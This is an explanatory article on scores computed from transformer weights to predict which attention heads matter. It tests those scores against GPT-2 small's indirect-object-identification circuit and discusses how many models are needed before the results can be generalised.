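# When to trust a weight-based predictor of importance in transformers: what one model and one circuit show, and what replication must add

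## Transformer circuits and the test case most predictors share

A weight-based importance predictor is a score, computed from a trained neural network's weights alone, that ranks the network's parts by how much the network relies on them. The networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and the parts are usually attention heads, small units that carry information from one word to another. These scores come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations into steps a person can follow. Researchers have mostly tried them first on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and specifically on 26 of its attention heads that complete a certain kind of sentence with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped those heads, and researchers now usually check the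 scores against that map.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

Each token position has its own vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the sum of two learned encodings, one for the token and one for its position. Twelve layers then add to it, one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers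 read from the stream through a linear map and write to it by addition, so whatever a head writes in layer 2 is still there for a head in layer 9 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into logits.

Each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, for a total of 144. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so it is legitimate to study each one separately. By convention, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

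A head has four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output. They act in pairs, and multiplying out each pair gives the two matrices that describe the head:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Up to a constant, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the head works like this:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

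Here $x_i$ is the vector at the current position and $x_j$ is the vector at that position or an earlier one. The model converts the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, which form the attention pattern. The QK matrix therefore determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them. These two roles are separable in that the head's output is a linear function of its input when the attention pattern is held fixed.

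A head's QK and OV matrices are both 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream, and the part one head writes to can easily have no overlap with the part a later head reads from. When the two do overlap, the earlier head's output can change which positions the later head attends to, through its queries or keys, or what it copies from them, through its values. Elhage and colleagues measured the strength of such a link by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix with the later head's QK or OV matrix, and many later weight-based scores build on that product.

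### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as the subgraph responsible for the behaviour. Researchers have to intervene on a component to show that it is responsible, because an attention head can be active during a task without contributing to it.

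In ablation, the simplest intervention, the experimenter removes a component's contribution and measures how the behaviour changes. The obvious method is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammatical information but removes the original names and the fact that one of them repeats.

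Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes it as measuring how the model's answer would have changed had that one component processed the other input. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which limits the change to a chosen route through the model. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then patches one head while holding every other head at its original output, and records the resulting input to one chosen receiver. A final run on the original prompt gives the receiver that input and recomputes everything downstream. This distinguishes a head that writes directly to the output from one that works through other heads.

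### The IOI circuit on one sentence

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

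Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. The circuit does roughly this, using 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | marks the name as a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | records that "John" came just before |
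| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | marks the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | mostly idle until the name movers fail |

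At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly. A previous-token head has already stored, at "went", the fact that the preceding token was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" matches this stored information and attends to "went". In other settings, induction heads continue repeated sequences by promoting "B" after "A B … A", but here their output indicates the position of the first "John".

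The S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name, act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the pointer and write it into the queries of the name movers, which then attend mainly to "Mary". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what the S-inhibition heads write, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Position had more than twice the effect of identity. The name movers then copy what they attend to. To check this, the researchers passed name vectors through each name mover's OV matrix. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

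Two classes of heads fit the three-step account less well. The negative name movers lower the model's preference for the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. They found the backup heads by accident, when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers in behavior.

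The search ran backwards from the output. Path patching from every head to the logits identified the name movers and negative name movers. Patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching into those heads' values identified two duplicate-token and two induction heads. Patching into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads, and patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three weaker circuit members (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). The backups were the heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded a 2% cut-off after the name movers were removed.

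With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their logit differences. These stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or class by class, but a greedy search found subsets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. Parts of the model outside the circuit evidently matter too. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact throughout and never considered them for the circuit, but without the MLPs after the first layer, the model prefers the wrong name.

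The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a token position, and there are many more pairs than heads.

### How it became the answer key

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit became a common test case partly because it came early. Neel Nanda, introducing *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, thought it was perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model, as opposed to a toy one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing the task: the answer is a single token and easy to score, the templates vary along controlled dimensions, and there is existing literature for comparison. The circuit's published description is also unusually detailed. It names heads, assigns them roles and states which class feeds which, so *Every Component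 Is a Lookup* (2026) could test a new attribution method on individual connections, such as the one from S-inhibition heads to name-mover queries.

Earlier use of IOI led to more. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI with 10,000 examples per data split. Haklay and colleagues asked an automated research agent to reproduce six published analyses, including the IOI one, and found that the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the circuit's heads from memory. The list of heads is not fully settled, however, since *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) counts roughly 15 and Haklay and colleagues count 18.

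### Reading importance from weights

A weight-based importance predictor takes the weights of one trained model and returns a number for each component or pair of components. It uses no prompts, activations or gradients. The number is meant to track causal importance, which is the change in a specified behaviour when the component is ablated.

Weight-based predictors are attractive mainly because they don't depend on inputs. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that results from running a model on chosen sentences depend on those sentences, whereas weights can reveal properties of the model as a whole. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, want to describe all the heads before choosing a task to study. They compute the strength of every link from an earlier head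 to a later one, once per model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs of heads. Because each head's matrices have low rank, the computation needs only small matrices, which cuts peak memory about a thousandfold on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 1,024 heads.

The weights do seem to hold much of the circuit. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split each head's matrices into simpler pieces and recovered the signal for almost the full IOI circuit without running GPT-2 small. But their search started from links between heads that Wang and colleagues had already established by running the model, and a survey of an unmapped model would have no such links to start from.

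The alternatives all require running the model. The score in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) is the average rise in prediction error when one head is masked, so ranking every head in GPT-2 small would take 144 ablated passes over a set of texts, plus an intact one. Patching needs matched pairs of prompts, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, object that the choice of pairs affects which circuit is found. Their own method ranks components by gradients, which measure how the task's error would respond to small changes in each weight. It needs no matched pairs, but it does need many paraphrased prompts and a definition of success. Li and colleagues also correlate the heads' activity over 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, which requires running the model but doesn't require a task. They used this activity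 measure, not their weight-based one, to group the IOI heads by role.

A weight-based score doesn't show whether the model uses a connection. Li and colleagues say that theirs measures one head's capacity to influence another, and that a strong link may go unused on a given input. Whether capacity predicts importance is an empirical question, so these scores need to be checked against components whose importance is already known.

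A new score that puts the IOI heads near the top of GPT-2 small's 144 has matched one list, for one behaviour, in one trained network. A general claim about how transformers are built must also hold for other behaviours and for networks of other sizes, designs and training histories, and there is direct evidence that these differ. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads writing directly to the output did not attend to the two names at all. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), removing a single head did 80% of the possible damage to the IOI task in three Qwen2.5 models, while Pythia models required the removal of two to five. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared seven models and found that the QK matrices of the strongest previous-token heads look different depending on how the model encodes position. A score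 that identifies such heads by how their QK matrices look in GPT-2 small could pass its test there and miss the heads that do the same job in Llama.

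## Stating the claim: what one model and one circuit can establish

Someone who finds that a score ranks the IOI heads well in GPT-2 small could cite the result for a modest claim about that network or for a sweeping one about transformers. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework for judging work in this field, separates the number a study measures from the sentence its authors write about it, and asks whether the number justifies the sentence at the level at which they state it. Here the number might be the probability that a randomly chosen IOI head outscores a randomly chosen head from outside the circuit, which would be 50% for a useless score. The sentence could be any of these, from narrowest to broadest:

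| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The score ranks the IOI heads in GPT-2 small | The IOI heads score no higher than the rest, or the top-scoring heads turn out not to matter when ablated |
| It works for other circuits in GPT-2 small | Another well-mapped circuit, such as the one that completes a span of years with a later year, whose heads get ordinary scores |
| It works for seed replicates, meaning copies trained in the same way from different random starting weights | A copy that completes the sentences just as well, but whose important heads get ordinary scores |
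| It works for a model family | A larger or smaller GPT-2 in which it fails |
| It works for all models with a given design feature, such as one way of encoding position | One model with that feature in which it fails |
| It works for transformers in general | Any transformer in which it fails |

To be testable, each claim also needs a threshold for "works", fixed in advance, such as an 80% chance that a circuit head outscores a head outside the circuit. It needs a stated scope too, either all cases or only most of them. A single failure refutes a claim about all transformers, but refuting a claim about most transformers takes a sample of models.

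The claims on the ladder also don't form a strict sequence, because evidence for one may not support another. Success on five more circuits in GPT-2 small would support the claim about other circuits but provide no evidence about a retrained copy, since all five tests would use the same weights. Likewise, testing ten retrained copies only on IOI would provide no evidence about other circuits.

Low scores for a new model's important heads count against the predictor only if the model can do the task and the list of important heads is correct. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, discuss the same problem in neuroscience, where studies often rely on recordings from two monkeys. A test that sometimes misses real effects can give a negative result in one animal even if every animal has the effect.

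### What a single case can do

One case can prove that something exists. Fries and Maris give the example of a talking dog, which anyone could report without first studying a sample of dogs. Likewise, if a properly controlled test shows that a score computed from GPT-2 small's weights picks out the model's important heads, then weights alone contain that information in at least one real model, and results from other models would not overturn this.

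One case can also refute a universal claim. Li measured how much the QK matrices of previous-token heads rotate vectors, using the imaginary share of each matrix's eigenvalues. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, the IOI circuit's main previous-token head, ranked at the 22nd percentile of the model's heads. In three models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating queries and keys, the typical strong previous-token head fell between the 79th and 89th percentiles. Any one of those three models would refute a general rule that previous-token heads have low rotation, which someone might have inferred from GPT-2 small alone.

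Finally, a single case can supply a hypothesis, but the data that suggested it can't also confirm it. There are many ways to compute a score from a few weight matrices, and a researcher who tries enough of them on GPT-2 small will eventually find one that ranks the IOI heads well by luck. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* that, when there is no real effect, a researcher testing at the 5% level needs about 20 independent analyses, on average, to find one that is significant in one subject. Finding one that is significant in both of two subjects takes 400, and in all three of three subjects, 8,000. Testing a score on even two more models therefore protects well against luck, as long as the researcher computes it the same way on all three.

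### What it leaves open

A single test can't separate the merit of the score from the quirks of the model. Suppose the score's performance on circuit $c$ in model $m$ is the sum of an overall level, a deviation for the model, a deviation for the circuit and a remainder:

$$y_{mc} = \mu + a_m + b_c + e_{mc}$$

Testing the score on IOI in GPT-2 small gives one value of $y$. A good score in a typical model could produce that value, and so could a poor score in a model that happens to suit it. With $M$ models and $C$ circuits, tested in every combination and drawn independently, the variance of the average result is

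$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MC}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the matching deviation. Adding circuits reduces the terms that contain $C$, but $\sigma_a^2/M$ doesn't shrink until someone adds models. More test sentences don't help with it either.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how a single network can mislead. Thousands of papers have analysed the original copy. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 new copies with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. On most benchmarks the original fell within the range of the new copies, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them on a reading-comprehension test. Anyone who judged BERT's design by the original alone would have overestimated it on the first task and underestimated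 it on the second. Chance may not fully explain these differences, because the training setups also differed slightly. Sellam and colleagues conclude that findings from one network apply to that network, and not necessarily to the procedure that produced it. They also point out that nobody can estimate the variation between training runs from a single run.

### How many models it takes

The share of models in which a score works is a quantity that researchers can bound. Call it $p$. If someone draws $n$ models independently at random, the probability that the score works in all of them is $p^n$. When it does work in all of them, the data rule out, at the 95% level, every $p$ for which that outcome had less than a 5% chance. The smallest share that survives is

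$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This assumes that the test in each model gives a clear yes or no. A useless score will sometimes pass by luck, and Fries and Maris use a version of the formula that allows for this. If the test in each model has a false-positive rate of 5% and never misses a real effect, the bound falls to $(0.05^{1/n} - 0.05)/0.95$.

| Models tested, all successes | Lower bound on the share | Lower bound with 5% false positives |
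|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 53% |
| 7 | 65% | 63% |
| 14 | 81% | 80% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

One success is therefore compatible with a score that works in only one model in twenty. Allowing for false positives, it is compatible with a score that works in none, since a useless score would pass 5% of the time. Fries and Maris suggest that a bound below 50% is too weak to be useful, so at least five models are needed. With seven models, a single failure lowers the bound from 65% to 48% by the exact binomial calculation.

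These are lower bounds, so after seven successes the true share could still be 100%. Finding out whether any model has an effect takes much less data than finding out how common the effect is. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) gives the example of six significant results in ten subjects. That would happen about three times in a million if no subject had the effect, yet the lower bound on the share of subjects who have it is only about 25%.

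The $n$ in the formula counts models rather than attention heads, because all the heads in a model share one training run. Fries and Maris make a similar point about neurons, that a hundred of them recorded from two monkeys support a conclusion only about those two monkeys, however small the p-value. In Li's comparison of rotary and non-rotary models, the p-value for the difference was 0.000025 when the unit was the head and 0.029 when it was the model, which Li calls "the honest experimental unit". The two groups of models separated perfectly, but there are only 35 ways to choose which three of the seven carry the rotary label, so the p-value could not have been below 1/35.

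### Why the bound flatters

The calculation assumes that models are drawn independently and at random from a defined population, but published models aren't. Sean Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, so the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones. It also isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be.

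Models also resemble each other. Li's seven include two Pythia models, and EleutherAI, which trained them, also trained GPT-Neo on the same dataset. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they shared neither, so picking good models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

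A standard correction in survey statistics, the Kish formula, converts $n$ correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If the successes of a weight-based score were equally correlated, nine successes out of nine would put the lower bound near 25%, compared with 72% if the models were independent. Adding more models could raise the bound only to about 31%, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\bar{\phi}$, which is about 2.6 here.

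That is only an illustration. Putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the bound is a rough approximation, and nobody knows whether the internal structure of different models is more or less alike than their wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.1, seven successes would still give a bound of about 50%. We can't tell from the successes which figure is right, because an unbroken run of them looks the same whether the models are unrelated or nearly identical.

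The calculation is best justified for seed replicates. The population is every network that one training procedure could produce from different random starting weights, and each new run is an independent draw from it. Success in all 25 new BERTs would put the bound at 89%, but only for models trained in that way. The bound is least justified for transformers in general, which people would most like to make claims about.

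### When two circuits are the same

Testing a score in a second model requires finding the corresponding heads there, and Trott asks what "corresponding" means. He defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and asks what it would take for two instances to have the same circuit. Heads can't be matched by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Head 9.9 is a name mover in the original GPT-2 small, but that is no reason to expect head 9.9 to be one in a retrained GPT-2 small.

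Trott proposes five axes along which circuits could correspond:

- Functional: the components do the same job. For IOI, ablating them would reduce each model's preference for the right name.
- Positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they form at the same point in training. Several kinds of circuit start to appear after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, as S-inhibition heads feed name movers.
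- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or structure in the space of weights.

Two circuits can match on some axes but not on others. In Trott's experiment on retrained Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token were much more consistent in when they formed than in where they formed.

A weight-based importance predictor needs configurational correspondence because it can carry over to a new model only if the important heads there share the weight property that the score measures. It also needs functional correspondence, because researchers must identify the important heads by ablation before they can check the score against them. Developmental correspondence is irrelevant to the predictor. Positional correspondence can mislead, since a score that mostly tracks depth could succeed wherever the important heads sit in similar layers.

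Li notes that a head's query and key matrices can change in ways that cancel out, leaving their product and the head's behaviour unchanged. The weights therefore don't have to match number for number, but the correspondence must hold for the quantities that such changes preserve, and a usable score must depend on those quantities.

For scores that multiply two heads' matrices, the configurational requirement is also relational, in that the same connections between heads must exist and be visible in the weights. There is a little evidence that this kind of correspondence generalizes across models better than a property of single heads. Li computed the strength of the link from every earlier head to each of three induction heads in GPT-2 small, and the previous-token head 4.11 ranked first every time, out of 60 or 72 candidates. In Pythia-410m, which uses rotary positions, one previous-token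 head again ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of 128 to 176 candidates. The result held in both models even though the QK matrices of previous-token heads look very different in these two kinds of model. Two models are a very small sample, but there was even less evidence before Li's work. Trott wrote in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that, as far as he knew, the configurational axis was the only one that nobody had examined for induction heads.

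### Does interpretability need general claims?

One objection is that interpretability may aim only to describe individual models. Psychologists call such research idiographic, as opposed to nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Trott accepts that generalisation would not be a concern if the field were idiographic, but replies that it mostly isn't. Its researchers have long hoped to find universal circuits, partly because the work would be much easier if findings from one model applied to others. They have had some success. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites consistent IOI circuits across Pythia models of different sizes, and heads in several model families that produce the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday".

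The objection is weaker still for weight-based predictors. Describing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is worthwhile even if no other model contains it. Predicting that circuit from the weights is of little use in itself, because Wang and colleagues have already published the list of heads. A predictor becomes useful for circuits with no such list, whether in GPT-2 small or in other models. A researcher interested only in GPT-2 small can reasonably ignore the upper part of the ladder, but still has to test the predictor on other circuits.

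Another objection is that shared function is enough, so if ablating a set of heads in each of two models has the same effect, it shouldn't matter when the heads formed or what their weights look like. Trott mostly agrees. He thinks function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and compares this to evolution, where different organisms often solve a problem in different ways. He sees the other axes as additional ways to describe similarities and differences, and thinks agreement on several of them gives more confidence that a match is real.

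If models can perform the same function with different machinery, then finding the function in a new model doesn't show that a weight-based predictor will work there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that an algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. For IOI, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from earlier findings that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. To compare two models, they made variants of each by altering only components outside its circuit, then tested whether similarity between internal representations could distinguish a model's own variants from the other model. A score of 1 means it could not. Pairs within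 a family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs that mixed GPT-2 and Pythia averaged 0.13.

Their measure compares representations, not weights, so it doesn't predict whether any particular score will fail in Pythia. It does suggest that Pythia is a harder test than GPT-2 medium for a score developed on GPT-2 small, and that success in Pythia would be stronger evidence for the score.

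## How importance scores are read from weights

Few published weight-based scores for attention heads measure importance directly. Most measure how closely the directions an earlier head writes to match the directions a later head reads from. Using these scores to list important heads therefore requires a further argument that strongly linked heads are important. The scores differ in which matrices they multiply, how they handle the size of the weights, and whether they treat each head whole or in pieces.

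### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score, which most later work either modifies or competes with. For two matrices it is

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_1$ describes what the earlier head writes, and in the notation used so far it is $W_{OV}^{\top}$. $W_2$ comes from the later head and depends on the route: $W_{QK}$ if the signal enters through the queries, $W_{QK}^{\top}$ if it enters through the keys, and $W_{OV}^{\top}$ if it enters through the values. (Code libraries multiply in different orders, which moves the transposes around.) The score is 0 when the later head reads nothing that the earlier one can write, and it can't exceed 1. Two randomly oriented matrices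 in GPT-2 small would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so even a score of 0.1 would be far above chance.

The score worked on small models. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found high key scores between previous-token heads and the induction heads that depend on them. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads already known to interact in the IOI circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2024), who found the score very noisy in larger models.

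A noisy score can still contain some signal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in Pythia models, heads with induction-like attention had higher key scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did, with every p-value at or below 0.0083. However, a difference between groups can be statistically clear even when the groups overlap too much to identify individual heads by their scores.

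Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the formula. Dividing by the two norms removes each matrix's overall size, but the directions in which a matrix is strongest still dominate the result, so two heads can score highly because a few strong directions line up. The score also changes substantially under a routine simplification of the weights that leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the highest scores often go to pairs of heads in distant layers, such as layers 1 and 11, and many of these heads have no known role.

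### Splitting heads into components

Merullo and colleagues suspected that heads communicate through only a few directions, which the score for a whole head averages away. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece, or component, reads along one direction $v_i$ and writes along one direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. The directions $u_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components, numbered from zero in order of decreasing strength. For example, 8.6.2 is component 2 of head 8.6.

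When the composition score is applied to one component, the strength $s_i$ appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels:

$$\mathrm{CS}_i = \frac{\lVert u_i^{\top} W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}, \qquad \mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\, \mathrm{CS}_i^2$$

The second equation holds because the $v_i$ are orthogonal. It shows that the squared score for the whole head is a weighted average of the squared scores for its components. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components, of which 63 score the chance value of 0.036 and one scores 0.2. The whole head then scores only 0.044, which would be hard to tell from chance. If the component that matters is also a weak one, it raises the head's score even less.

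Merullo and colleagues scored every component of the four S-inhibition heads, which act on the name movers' queries, against the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. The largest of 64 values drawn from a bell curve is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One component also stood out in each of the other three heads. The duplicate-token head 3.0 had two such components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which feed the values of the S-inhibition heads.

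To test whether the model uses these components, the researchers deleted them one at a time by setting $s_i$ to zero. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong name. Deleting a head's highest-scoring component generally lowered this score by 7–14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

They also did the reverse, keeping only one component in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the highest-scoring component lowered the inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the strongest component, the one with the largest $s_i$, lowered it to 0.04. In these heads, how strongly a component writes was a poor guide to whether it carried the inhibition signal, and its match with the later head was a much better one.

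The method failed for links through keys. When Merullo and colleagues split the previous-token head 4.11 into components and scored each against induction head 5.5, none stood out. Yet Yamagiwa and colleagues, using a score that compares whole heads, found strong key links from 4.11 to induction heads. The SVD test looks for one dominant component inside a head, so it can miss a strong link that is spread over many. Such a spread would make sense here, since an induction head has to match a token's identity, which probably takes many directions, while indicating which of two names to avoid can be done with one.

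Merullo and colleagues began their weight-only search for the rest of the circuit at 7.9.6, a component of a known S-inhibition head. They looked for heads that scored highly as its inputs or outputs, and members of the IOI circuit stood out more than they did without the decomposition. They judged this by eye from plots and gave no error rate, so the result doesn't show how many false positives to expect in another model.

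The same search also produced a counterexample. Among all heads in GPT-2 small, 8.3 had the component most strongly linked to the queries of name mover 9.9, but deleting that component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 isn't an unlabelled name mover, because it scored 0% on a test of whether a head copies the token it attends to, while 9.9 scored 100%. It seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. For example, it attends to "pork" much more after "I see the pork. I am eating" than when the last word is "drinking". Merullo and colleagues suggest that its output signals to 9.9 which words are relevant, but when they tested this by adding that signal to the model, the results were inconsistent across examples.

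As a follow-up, they studied Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size that encodes position differently. Using path patching on IOI prompts, they found an S-inhibition head, 6.6, that feeds a name mover, 9.5. One component, 6.6.2, carried most of the inhibition signal, and an induction head had a strong value link to it. Adding this component to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened it. This evidence is encouraging but partial, because it concerns one S-inhibition head that they had found by running the model. They also say that Pythia's rotary position embeddings prevent a clean calculation of query and key scores, so the link to the name mover, which was the main GPT-2 result, could not be tested from the weights in the same way.

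### The projection kernel

The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues deals with the scaling problem by discarding strength altogether. The directions that a head can write to form a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and so do the directions from which it can read its queries, keys or values. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the score is

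$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^{\top} U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, taken from the best-aligned pair of directions to the worst. The score is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 64 for identical ones. If the subspaces share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. For a query link, the calculation needs only the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's query matrix. The composition score also includes the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's key matrix.

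The average overlap between random subspaces serves as a reference value. In GPT-2 small it is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 by Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this reference as a significance test, because even the real scores that most resemble the random ones have a visibly different spread.

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the composition score mostly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 depending on the route. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The choice of formula therefore matters most for the top-ranked pairs, which are the ones a researcher looking for important heads mainly cares about.

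To compare the scores, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each score and checked how early heads with a known role appeared. They summarised each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small as positives, so a random ranking would get roughly 0.25. The table gives averages over query, key and value links.

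| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Composition score from two matrices only | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The two-matrix version uses the same matrices as the projection kernel but keeps their scaling. The last two rows are general-purpose measures of how similar two matrices are. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the chance level depends on the share of labelled heads. The composition score in GPT-2 small is close to chance, which fits what Merullo and colleagues reported. The projection kernel has the best average in all three models but not the best score on every route. For value links in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.289, compared with 0.428 for Procrustes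 similarity.

These numbers are weaker evidence about importance than they may seem. The IOI circuit has only 26 heads, so at least ten of the 36 positives are not in it. Yamagiwa and colleagues added them because they behave like previous-token or induction heads, without requiring evidence that the model relies on them for IOI. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of ablation effects, so a head whose removal ruins performance on the task counts the same as one whose removal barely matters.

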